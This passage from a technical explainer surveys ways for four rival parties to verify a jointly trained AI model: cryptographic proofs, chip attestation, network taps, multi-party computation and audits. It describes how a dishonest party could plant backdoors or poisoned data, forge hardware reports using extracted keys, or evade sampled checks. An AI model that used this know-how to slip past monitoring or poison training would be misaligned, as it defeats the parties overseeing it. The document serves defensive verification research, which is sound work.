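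| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the security proof for the fastest version is incomplete |

The tests used different GPUs and text lengths, so the speeds are not directly comparable. FlashProve-Next is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its results need outside confirmation more than those of the other two.

### Why an inference proof does not prove training

Anthropic suggested that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). Such requirements would probably cover training as well as use, but an inference proof shows only that the committed weights produced a reply, not how those weights were made. If D planted a backdoor before the parties committed to the final model, every reply that the backdoor altered would still come with a valid proof.

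Inference proofs help detect a model swap, which verifying the training alone cannot do. If the parties verify the training and record a commitment to the final weights, users can use inference proofs to check that the service still runs those weights. The parties must still verify the training, because an inference proof does not show how the model was trained.

A proof of training also has to cover the backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimiser's update. It must cover both for every step and show that each step started from the result of the previous one. If proving training cost 70 times as much as training, proving a $100 million run would cost $7 billion. This is only a rough comparison with FlashProve, but it explains why researchers have proved training only for small models or single steps.

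Garg and colleagues' *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The prover needed about an hour to process the data and under ten minutes for the final phase, and the proof was smaller than 350 MB.

zkDL, also from 2023, extended such proofs to deep networks. It proved one training step of a network with ten million parameters in less than a second. Kaizen, from 2024, took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier of similar size, but each new proof also covered all the earlier steps. The proof stayed at 1.63 MB however long the run lasted, and checking it took 130 milliseconds. This is closer to what A, B and C need, because a proof of one correct step does not rule out a forged step elsewhere.

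VeriLoRA (2026) scaled to models with 13 billion parameters by proving LoRA, a kind of training that takes less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Proving one step took about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need almost three days of proving on one GPU. That would be feasible for a final stage of training. The proof would not show that the data was genuine or harmless, and it would cover a version of the computation in finite-field arithmetic, not the GPU's actual computation.

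### A proposal for pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify pre-training, the long main stage of training, in June 2026. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Their design avoids most of this cost by proving only parts of the run that an auditor selects. Suppose D runs the training and A audits it:

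1. D commits to the training specification, the data and the starting weights.
2. A picks random examples from the data. D runs the first step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, D's GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. D links the roots in a chain so that it cannot change earlier ones. Devices called network taps copy and hash the traffic between D's machines.
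4. A signs the end of the chain. Only then does anyone reveal the random seed that selects the parts to check.
5. For each selected step, D reloads the stored weights, repeats the computation and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program checks the results against the Merkle roots, recomputes a random selection of them and compares the relevant ones with the network traffic.

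The network taps prevent D from forging a consistent record of a run that never took place. A physical tap that A owns gives the best protection. A network card that signs its own reports is easier to install but requires trusting the card's maker.

The virtual machine uses special circuits to check individual floating-point operations, including their rounding, instead of repeating the training step. This takes much less computation than running those operations as ordinary code inside the proof. The design avoids the mismatch between integer and floating-point models because it proves what the chip actually computed.

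For each large matrix it checks, the program recomputes 4,605 random entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that probability rises to 63 per cent. The auditor also checks only some of the steps, so D is even less likely to be caught if it changes only a few entries in a few steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use sampling because they have no equivalent of Freivalds' test for floating-point matrices. Such a test would catch a single wrong entry with little extra computation. They point to recent work on a sum-check protocol for approximate calculations as a possible solution.

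### What they measured and what they estimated

The proposal's title presents verification as possible, but nobody has built the complete system. The researchers measured the cost of some components:

- Making training exactly reproducible slowed a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight H100s.
- Computing the Merkle roots with their current code added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent.
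- Reproducible settings for one common way of splitting a layer across GPUs reduced communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. They propose new software to avoid this loss.

Other figures are projections:

- Better code would cut the cost of computing the Merkle roots to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.
- The total cost to the trainer would be about 2 to 10 per cent for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million.
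- The combined proof would take about 200 kilobytes, and verification would cost a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.
- A working prototype would be ready to deploy in about 36 months.

The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent adds the reproducibility overhead for the small model to the projected overhead of the Merkle roots. The total would be about 3 to 11.5 per cent with the measured overhead of the roots instead. Either figure would be acceptable for a shared run, but moving from eight GPUs to thousands may add new overhead.

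Storage also limits what an auditor can check. The design keeps the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes for the 405-billion-parameter model. To check older steps, D must keep far more data or replay the run from an earlier checkpoint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They think the riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. That claim seems to conflict with their own description of zkDL and VeriLoRA, unless they mean a proof of the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also have no reliable way yet to match network traffic with the calculations that produced it.

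The proposal does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which include many leading models
- reinforcement learning after pre-training
- training across several data centres
- traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

Because of the third gap, the proposal does not cover a training run in which A, B, C and D each contribute a data centre. It could cover pre-training if one party hosted it at a single site and let the other three install network taps there. Reinforcement learning would still need replay or another form of checking.

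## Hardware that reports what it ran

If a chip holds a private key that its owner cannot extract, it can sign a report of the software it is running. This is called attestation, and it takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. A, B and C check a signature instead of repeating D's work, but they have to trust the chip.

### How a machine reports its software

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware starts a loader, the loader starts the operating system, and the operating system starts the training program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a trusted platform module (TPM), usually a small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM keeps a register that software can change only by the rule

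new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

The register returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts. If D alters the operating system, the final value changes, and no later program can change it back. The scheme still depends on the code that takes the first measurement, because nothing measures that code.

Secure boot goes further and blocks unapproved system software from loading. The chip vendor normally approves the software, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier chosen by the parties could take over this role.

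Measured boot shows which software started, but an administrator could still read or alter the program while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the GPU.

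Suppose A wants to know what D's machine is running:

1. The chip maker has given the chip a private key and signed a certificate for the matching public key.
2. A sends the machine a fresh random number, so that D cannot reuse an old report.
3. The machine signs a report with the random number, the measurement of its software and a public key that the protected program has just created.
4. A checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the maker's root key. It then compares the measurement with the one it calculated from the agreed code.

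Each chip holds its own key, but the maker holds the root key used to certify every chip. A valid report shows that a chip certified by the maker loaded the agreed code. It does not show whether that code has bugs, what data it later read, or where the chip is.

### Releasing the data keys

Suppose D hosts the training machines. A, B and C send their text encrypted, and each keeps its decryption key on its own server. When D's machine starts, all three servers check its report against the run specification on the shared record. If the report matches, each server encrypts its decryption key with the public key in the report, so that only the protected program can read it, and sends it to the machine. If D adds even one line to the training program, the measurement in the report changes and the servers don't send their keys.

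Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes this arrangement for a finished model, in which a keyserver releases keys only to machines with a valid report. Anthropic is also exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers, as A, B and C would.

Separate keyservers give every party a veto. If B's server is offline when the machine restarts, training stops. B could divide its key among the other parties so that they can supply it when B's server is offline, but a large enough group of them could then collude to read B's text.

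### Working systems and their costs

AICert, a 2024 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, used a TPM to certify fine-tuning. It measured the software on a rented cloud machine, then bound the training code, settings and data to the resulting weights. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with public data, and no outsider had audited it. Its developers suggest that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that AICert does not detect poisoned data.

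A report made at startup also reveals little about what happens hours later. D could start the agreed program and then skip the data filter in one round of training. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by signing a record for each operation in every round, such as training on one party's data or averaging the updates. Each record contains hashes of the operation's inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching the output of one operation to the input of the next. The hashes won't match if D changes an update on its way to the averaging program, and a link will be missing if that program leaves out A's update. Each participant also signs its own records, so the auditor can identify who is responsible.

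A record proves only that the code ran at least once on those inputs, so the parties still need their shared seed to stop D from choosing among several runs.

Guo and colleagues tested the system with four data providers, each using one H100. Protection slowed the training of GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, by less than 10 per cent. Running each participant's whole job in a protected virtual machine, without the detailed records, caused a slowdown of up to 4 per cent. For a tiny image classifier the slowdown was 29 per cent, because the fixed overhead was large compared with the training time. A filter that removed abusive text added 2 per cent to the GPT-2 run, and an auditor could use its records to confirm, without seeing the text, that the filter had run.

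Signing a record took only 3 milliseconds. Most of the attestation time went into hashing, at 0.69 seconds per gigabyte of data.

The prototype does not fully test the design's main security feature. Guo and colleagues want the signing key to stay in a separate security processor, where leaks from ordinary memory cannot reveal it. AMD does not allow outsiders to change that processor's firmware, so the prototype uses a software TPM instead.

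A design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs keeps the trusted part small. A loader in an isolated virtual machine decrypts the weights and requests, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the serving software can change often without putting the decrypted data at risk. The design is a research sketch with no published costs. It relies on cloud companies for physical security because some accelerators do not fully support these protections.

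### Jobs that need many accelerators

No public test comes close to the scale of a leading training run. The GPT-2 test used four GPUs, each with its own complete copy of a small model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale training. The same applies to running the most powerful models, whose weights take several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training would also need room for the optimiser state. The parties would need a valid report from every accelerator and protection for all the data that passes between them. D could alter the intermediate results through a single unprotected accelerator.

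### The chip maker and the owner of the building

Attestation adds the chip maker to the list of parties that could manipulate the run. The maker, or anyone who obtains its root key, can certify a fake chip that signs anything. The maker could also build a flaw into the real chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. The layout was unchanged, so the sabotage was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A, B and C should count D and the maker as one party if the maker is based in D's country.

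People with physical access to a server are a more immediate threat. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older Intel servers, and Intel acknowledges that both can be used against its attestation keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to the current generation of server memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work.

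Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also used a report from a different machine to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work without protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

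The vendors do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that it could not update the memory encryption in existing processors. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw they used. Intel urged its customers to protect their machines physically.

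That advice works for a company that rents machines from a cloud provider it trusts. In the running example, though, D owns the building, and with an extracted key it could read the text of A, B and C and certify training that never took place. The design of Guo and colleagues would make it harder to steal the signing key by reading memory. But Battering RAM could also write to protected memory, and the design assumes an attacker who controls the software, not one with tools inside the server.

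Some operators now check where a machine is before trusting its report, or accept only listed processors in buildings known to be secure. The four parties can do the same by recording the identity of every chip they jointly install. They would also need guards from more than one organisation.

### Checks that need no shared chip

Rivals may never agree on one processor to trust. MIRI notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Open designs help because anyone can check them for flaws, but the parties must still confirm that the factory built the published design. Comparing a scanned chip with its design files remains an unsolved research problem.

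The parties can instead use chips from different makers and accept a result only when the chips agree. An attacker then has to compromise all of them in the same way. Comparing the results requires the chips to do identical arithmetic, which Cankaya's emulation of GPU rounding could provide.

Even an untrusted GPU can be useful for replay if it is not given the expected answer. Suppose A suspects that D has tampered with A's GPUs. A small, simple computer that A trusts sends them the inputs of one of D's training steps, without D's claimed result, and then compares their result with D's. A compromised GPU cannot simply copy D's false result, but it might recognise a particular input and return an answer that D arranged in advance.

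Power meters and other analog sensors measure a data centre's activity from outside the chips. They can help distinguish training from ordinary use and show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They reveal little about the model, which helps keep it confidential but also means they would miss a poisoned document that takes no extra computing.

A memory test could help verify that a model has been deleted. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it from unpredictable locations. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, its memory has no room for a hidden copy of the model. Speed matters because D could store the random data on another server. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, and fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. MIRI estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for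 the memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Its author, Naci Cankaya, knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's. The test also can't detect copies in another building.

Sealed enclosures can reveal that someone has opened a server. Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a highly capable state in the near future, so his design adds cameras, sensors or guards.

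### MIRI's design: only hashes and verdicts leave

MIRI's 2026 working draft combines several of these methods for two rival states. One runs a data centre and the other wants to check it. If D is the host and A the verifier, the design works as follows:

1. Passive glass splitters copy all traffic between a group of D's servers and the outside. A's network tap, a device with fixed circuits and no software, hashes the copy and sends out only the hashes.
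2. D receives the same output and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. D's relay then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or light, and A checks that the relay has not changed the hashes.
3. D keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each part contains.
4. Later, A picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated room in D's building. D supplies the matching data.
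5. Three separate computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules. D trusts one of them, A trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

Both sides inspect the glass splitters and one-way links, which contain no digital logic, so neither has to trust the other's chips. In the four-party run, B or C could supply the third computer.

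Requiring all three to agree protects D's secrets but lets D's computer block a verdict against D. A deliberate disagreement can also leak information. If A's computer disagrees only when a certain secret bit is 1, A learns that bit from whether there is a verdict. The parties therefore need a limit on the number of disagreements.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya aims for it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design also needs a filter, hardwired into a chip, that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but nobody has made one. How to install and power the taps safely is also unresolved.

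Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, the tap can monitor the text going into and out of a group of a few hundred accelerators. Monitoring a training run may require one perimeter around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it. Researchers are still studying whether passive splitters work on those links at a realistic cost.

D might also bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, not to eliminate them. In the isolated room, where A's computer handles D's secrets, leaking even a few bits could matter.

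The design also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden, but D in the running example is Byzantine and may not mind being caught.

### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, describes six methods states could use to check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. In principle, each method could be enough on its own, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

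| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips log their work for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Estimate total computing and compare it with declared work that others can repeat | Unsolved technical problems |
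| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Search for violations by each state's own means | Adversarial, and hard for others to verify |

The party that runs the computing declares its weights, data and code through technology that keeps them confidential. The other side supplies the tests. "Trusted clusters", small data centres that both sides can inspect and secure, analyse the data from the taps and sensors. A lot of information can enter a cluster, but only a small amount, such as a finding of compliance, can leave.

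The layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both rely on these clusters, so a flaw in the shared cluster could defeat both. According to the paper, states could probably evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation. They work best when a violation involves many staff, but planting a few hundred documents might take only one or two people.

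Half of the RAND framework is for detecting undeclared computing. A, B, C and D can mostly skip that half if they only want to protect their shared model, because whatever D trains privately cannot affect that model unless D brings it into the run. They need the other half, which is for checking that the declared training happened as described. A jointly inspected cluster would suit them well, since they could also use it to replay selected steps without sending data to any one party's building.

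### When to rely on attestation

A company that trusts its chip supplier and its data centre has strong practical reasons to use attestation. Most servers already have a TPM. In tests, attestation slowed GPT-2 by less than 10 per cent, while FlashProve and Sable take tens of times as long as the computation they prove. Attestation also works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and hides data from other software on the machine.

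Among rivals, hardware that reports what it ran replaces trust in D with trust in the chip maker and in whoever guards the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly finds that reports from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. The hardware may still be worthwhile if the chip maker is independent of all four parties and the parties guard the site together.

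The risk also depends on what the parties use attestation for. If D forges a report of a training step, the others can still detect the forgery by replaying that step on another maker's chips, but no later check can undo the theft if D extracts A's text or the model's weights. A, B and C can therefore use attestation as an extra check on correctness that adds little overhead, but they should keep any data whose theft would seriously harm them off machines that D alone controls.

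## Computing on data and models that no one party can read

Attested hardware keeps A's text secret only as long as nobody breaks the chip. Multi-party computation (MPC) needs no such chip. Each party splits its input into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, the parties calculate with the pieces, and they put together only the pieces of the result. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that this is possible for any function a computer can calculate. The obstacle is the amount of communication, because the parties have to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

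### Splitting a number into shares

Cryptographers call the pieces shares and the method secret sharing. Suppose A wants to share the number 30, and everyone calculates modulo 101. A picks three random numbers, 17, 88 and 60, and adds a fourth, 67, to bring the total to 232, which is 30 modulo 101. A keeps one of these additive shares and gives B, C and D one each. Even if B, C and D pool theirs, A's share could be any number from 0 to 100, so the secret could be too.

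Rebuilding the number takes all four shares, so D could destroy it by deleting one. A threshold scheme avoids this. A takes a curve that has the value 30 at x = 0 and is otherwise random, such as

f(x) = 30 + 5x + 7x²

and hands out its values at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 42, 68, 7 and 61 modulo 101. Any three points determine the curve. A, B and C, for example, calculate 3 × 42 − 3 × 68 + 7 = −71, which is 30 modulo 101. Two points fit a curve for every possible secret, so two colluding parties learn nothing.

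If D hands in a false share, the four points no longer fit one such curve, but A, B and C cannot tell from the numbers who lied. If A had used a straight line, they could identify the liar because the three honest points would line up, but any two parties could then read the secret. The parties can keep the three-share rule and still identify a liar by recording a commitment to every share.

### Adding and multiplying

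To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own two shares. To multiply a shared number by a number that everyone knows, each party multiplies its own share by that number. Neither operation requires the parties to exchange messages.

Before the parties can multiply two secret numbers, they need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Suppose the secrets are x = 6 and y = 7, and the triple is a = 20, b = 50 and c = 91, which is 1,000 modulo 101.

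1. The parties use their shares to calculate and publish x − a and y − b, which are 87 and 58 modulo 101. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random.
2. Each party multiplies its share of b by 87 and its share of a by 58, and adds both to its share of c. One party also adds 87 × 58.
3. The new shares add up to 91 + 87 × 50 + 58 × 20 + 87 × 58 = 10,647, which is 42 modulo 101, or 6 × 7.

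Every multiplication uses up a fresh triple. Anyone who knows the triple can work out the secrets. For example, adding a = 20 to the published 87 gives 107, which is 6 modulo 101, the secret value. So D must not prepare the triples alone. Many experiments assume an outside dealer who colludes with nobody. The four parties would have to find such a dealer or produce the triples jointly, which takes more work.

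Comparisons and other non-linear functions are harder, because the parties have to turn the shares into shares of single bits or approximate the function with many multiplications. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the communication between two parties who fine-tune a language model this way. Matrix products accounted for only 9 per cent of it, partly because the original weights were public. Three kinds of non-linear function accounted for nearly all the rest.

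### What the parties can rely on

The guarantee depends on how many parties are dishonest and what they are prepared to do.

- Semi-honest parties. Additive sharing protects A's input even if B, C and D compare everything they see. The result is correct because everyone follows the protocol.
- A Byzantine minority. If messages arrive by a known deadline, suitable protocols keep the inputs private, give the right result and finish even when the dishonest parties stop responding.
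- Byzantine parties that make up half the group or more. Suitable protocols still protect an honest party's input and keep it from accepting a wrong result, but a single party can abort the computation. It may even do so after learning the result and before the others learn it.

When two rivals run the computation on their own, either can always stop it, just as either can refuse to sign a shared record.

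A protocol for semi-honest parties gives no protection against a Byzantine one. In the first example, D could report its share as 68 instead of 67, and the others would accept 31 as the secret. To prevent this, the parties can also be given shares of a secret key k and of k times every number. To hide a change of 1, D would then have to change its share of k times the secret by k, which it does not know. D would have a 1 in 101 chance of guessing k modulo 101, but real systems use far larger numbers. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (Liu and Xing, 2020) puts the overhead of such protection at about 2 times on a local network and 2.7 times over longer distances, even with a dishonest majority.

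*Tetrad* (2021) fits the running example closely because it assumes four parties, at most one of them Byzantine, and messages that arrive on time. It splits each number into four shares and gives every party three of them. Three parties therefore hold each share, so if one lies about it, the other two can contradict the lie. But any two parties together hold all four shares, so C and D could collude to read A's text.

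Many practical protocols let one party abort the computation, even when most parties are honest, because this makes them faster. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues accept this limitation for training in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024). *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a protocol that catches a cheating server and continues without a restart, but needs an additional party whom everyone trusts to follow the rules. Research on language models offers weaker guarantees, since studies of private inference commonly assume semi-honest parties, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025).

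### Private inputs can still be poisoned

Even the strongest protocol only computes the agreed function on whatever inputs the parties supply. If D supplies poisoned documents, MPC trains on them correctly and hides them from A, B and C, who can only screen them by running an agreed filter on the shares.

Privacy also depends on what the parties reveal during the computation. Several earlier fine-tuning protocols revealed some intermediate results of each step to the data owner. Xie and colleagues used such results from a single batch of 32 examples to copy the other party's adapter, the small set of added weights being trained. In one test, the copy agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of new inputs. That figure overstates the leak, because on the three easier tasks a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed on up to 92.2 per cent. On the hardest task, the best copies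 reached 83 to 93 per cent, compared with at most 72 per cent for the data owner's own model. Xie and colleagues therefore keep everything hidden until training ends.

### Measured costs

The following tests all assume semi-honest parties. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran inference on an open model using two servers with one GPU each. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an older system, PUMA, as the first to handle a model with seven billion parameters.

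| Task | Parties | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 steps of adapter training for RoBERTa-large, on 32 short film reviews (Xie and colleagues) | Two and a dealer | 2.5 hours on a fast local network or 27.7 hours on a slower one; 3.9 TB sent per party |
| Fine-tuning an 85-million-parameter model on 2,500 examples (Lycklama and colleagues) | Three | 5.4 days, partly extrapolated |
| One pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over 64 tokens (Ma and colleagues) | Two and a dealer | 10.6 seconds, plus 160 GB of key material that works only once |
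| Generating one token with a 7-billion-parameter model (PUMA) | Three | About 5 minutes |

The reviews in the first test averaged 17 tokens, so training ran at about nine tokens per second. At that speed, training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take roughly 3,800 years, even for a model as small as RoBERTa-large. More machines and faster links would help, but not enough to make pre-training practical.

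Other setups give very different figures. *PriFFT* (2025) reports 40 to 85 minutes for fine-tuning a small model on 67,300 film-review examples, with one client and one server. By contrast, one training step took 7,287 seconds, or about two hours, in a *SecP-Tuning* (2025) test over a slow connection. The paper's own method took 211 seconds because it skips the backward pass, but Xie and colleagues used the results revealed by this and other protocols to copy adapters.

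Rounding can also make a training run hard to reproduce. In Xie and colleagues' system, each party rounds its own shares, which occasionally produces a wildly wrong number. The program detects the damaged steps and discards them without revealing which they were. It discarded about a tenth of the steps on the shortest texts and half on the longest, yet accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. Because these failures depend on the random shares, a replay would probably discard different steps and end with a different model. Exact rounding avoids this but takes more communication.

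MPC is therefore better suited to small, important computations, such as scoring a model on private test questions or screening a sample of D's data. With Ma and colleagues' system, screening 1,000 conversations of 64 tokens each would take about three hours and 160 TB of key material.

### Encrypted computing on one machine

Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine calculate with encrypted numbers. A toy version hides a number by adding a secret key modulo 101. With the keys 40 and 70, the numbers 5 and 8 become 45 and 78. The machine adds these modulo 101 and gets 22. The owner subtracts both keys, again modulo 101, and gets 13, which is 5 + 8. Real schemes can multiply as well, but each operation adds noise to the encrypted number, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt correctly. The machine therefore has to refresh the numbers from time to time, a slow step called bootstrapping.

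Bootstrapping took 62.3 per cent of the running time in NEXUS, an earlier system. *ENSI* (2025) cut that share to 1 per cent by combining bootstrapping with another operation, and handled inputs of 2,048 tokens on a model with 700 million parameters. Training is much further from practical use. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites a test by Rho and colleagues in which training a two-layer model for one pass through a small data set took 67.1 hours on eight GPUs.

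This method saves the parties from exchanging messages at every step, but encryption alone does not show that the machine did the right calculation. If D runs the machine, D can add 1 to the encrypted answer as easily as it can add two inputs, and the owner will decrypt 14 and see nothing wrong.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the secrecy of the prompt to partly check D's computation. The user hides a few test tokens with known results among the prompt's encrypted tokens. With three test tokens and a prompt of 100, D has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing where they are. This catches a provider that uses a different model throughout, but if D computes all but one of the 103 tokens correctly, it escapes detection 97 per cent of the time. Detecting small changes reliably still requires a proof or a replay.

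### Adding updates that nobody can see

When each party trains on its own data, the group needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation computes this sum much faster than general MPC. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which each pair of parties agrees on a random mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

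In the earlier example, A, B and C propose raising a weight by 1 and D proposes lowering it by 7. Each pair shares a mask: 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, 5 for A and D, 44 for B and C, 8 for B and D, and 21 for C and D. The first party in each pair adds the mask to its update and the second subtracts it. Modulo 101, A, B, C and D send 48, 23, 67 and 60. The masks cancel when these are added, giving a total of 97, or −4, without any party seeing another's update.

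But nobody can see that D's update is an outlier. Robust merging rules have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The median of the real updates is 1, for example, but nobody can compute it from the masked numbers. Bottoni and colleagues let the parties verify that an aggregator added the updates correctly, but a correct sum still includes D's −7.

The usual defense is to make each party prove that its hidden update lies within agreed bounds. Bottoni and colleagues describe RoFL, a system in which each party commits to its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the bounds. If updates must lie between −1 and 1, D cannot send −7, but it can still send −1, which makes the average 0.5 instead of 1. The proofs take a lot of computing, and they don't catch a poisoned update of normal size.

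The parties could also run the robust rule under MPC, so that they learn only the merged update. With four parties, dropping the highest and lowest proposals takes four comparisons per weight. Each merge of a model with eight billion weights would take 32 billion secret comparisons, so proofs of bounds are more realistic for a large model.

### Joint control of the finished model

After training, the parties may want to ensure that nobody can release or change the model alone. They can encrypt the weights with a threshold key, which is split into shares like the threshold beacon's key. To decrypt the weights, three parties each apply their share to the encrypted file and combine the results, without assembling the private key. They can sign updates the same way, and users' software can reject any version without the joint signature. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, joint signing took at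 most 300 milliseconds over a wide-area network.

The parties need to refresh their shares regularly, because an intruder might steal one from A this year and two more from B and C next year, then combine them to recover the secret. They can do this by adding new shares of zero to the existing shares. In the threshold example, adding the values of 3x + x² changes the shares from 42, 68, 7 and 61 to 46, 78, 25 and 89. The secret is still 30, but old shares can no longer be combined with new ones to recover it.

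None of this keeps the weights secret from a party that has already held them unencrypted. If D hosted the training on ordinary chips, it could have copied the weights before anyone encrypted them. If three parties later decrypt the model on one party's server, that party could also copy the weights. The threshold key gives real control only if the weights stay inside MPC or protected hardware from the first training step and throughout their use. MPC is too slow for that with a large model, so the remaining option is protected hardware at a site that the parties guard together. Joint use also requires the parties to stay online, unless they use MPC once to set up an obfuscated program that can run without them.

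Even after a leak, the joint signature prevents D from passing off an altered version as the model the group approved, though D can still run its copy in private.

### Auditing data that stayed private

Suppose the model gives a suspicious answer a year after training, and A wants to know whose data caused it. D could enter a clean data set into the audit instead of the one it trained on. Lycklama and colleagues' system, Arc, prevents this by having every party commit to its data during training and sign a receipt that links those commitments to the random choices and the final model. In an audit, each party enters its data into MPC again, and the protocol first checks that the data matches the receipt.

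Recomputing an ordinary hash under MPC would be slow, so Arc treats the data as a polynomial. If D's data are 3, 1 and 4, the polynomial is 3z + z² + 4z³. After D has entered its data, the parties draw a random point, say z = 5, where the polynomial's value is 35 modulo 101. If D entered a 5 instead of the 4 it committed to, the shares give 59, which D cannot reconcile with its commitment. The parties can calculate the value from their shares and need to send messages only to publish the result. An added random number hides the value. The polynomials for two different lists of d numbers agree at no more than d points, so with a large enough modulus D has almost no chance of changing its data undetected.

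For the model with 85 million parameters, these checks added 11 minutes to the 5.4 days of training. A standard hash would have added 1.1 days, and an older kind of commitment would have added 16 weeks. The training receipt is 496 bytes long.

The audit can then estimate which training examples most influenced the answer, without showing the examples to anyone. D might try to block an unwelcome audit by aborting, so Arc requires a protocol that identifies whoever aborts. The parties first use a faster protocol without this feature. If it fails, they start again with the slower one, and the receipts ensure that each party enters the same data as before.

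Lycklama and colleagues consider training even this small model over a wide-area network, with protection against Byzantine parties, to be beyond the state of the art. The receipts do not require training under MPC, because Arc also works with training on unencrypted data if a proof of correct training replaces the joint signature. A, B, C and D could therefore train on jointly guarded hardware and use MPC only for occasional audits of a small sample.

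## Cryptographic obfuscation

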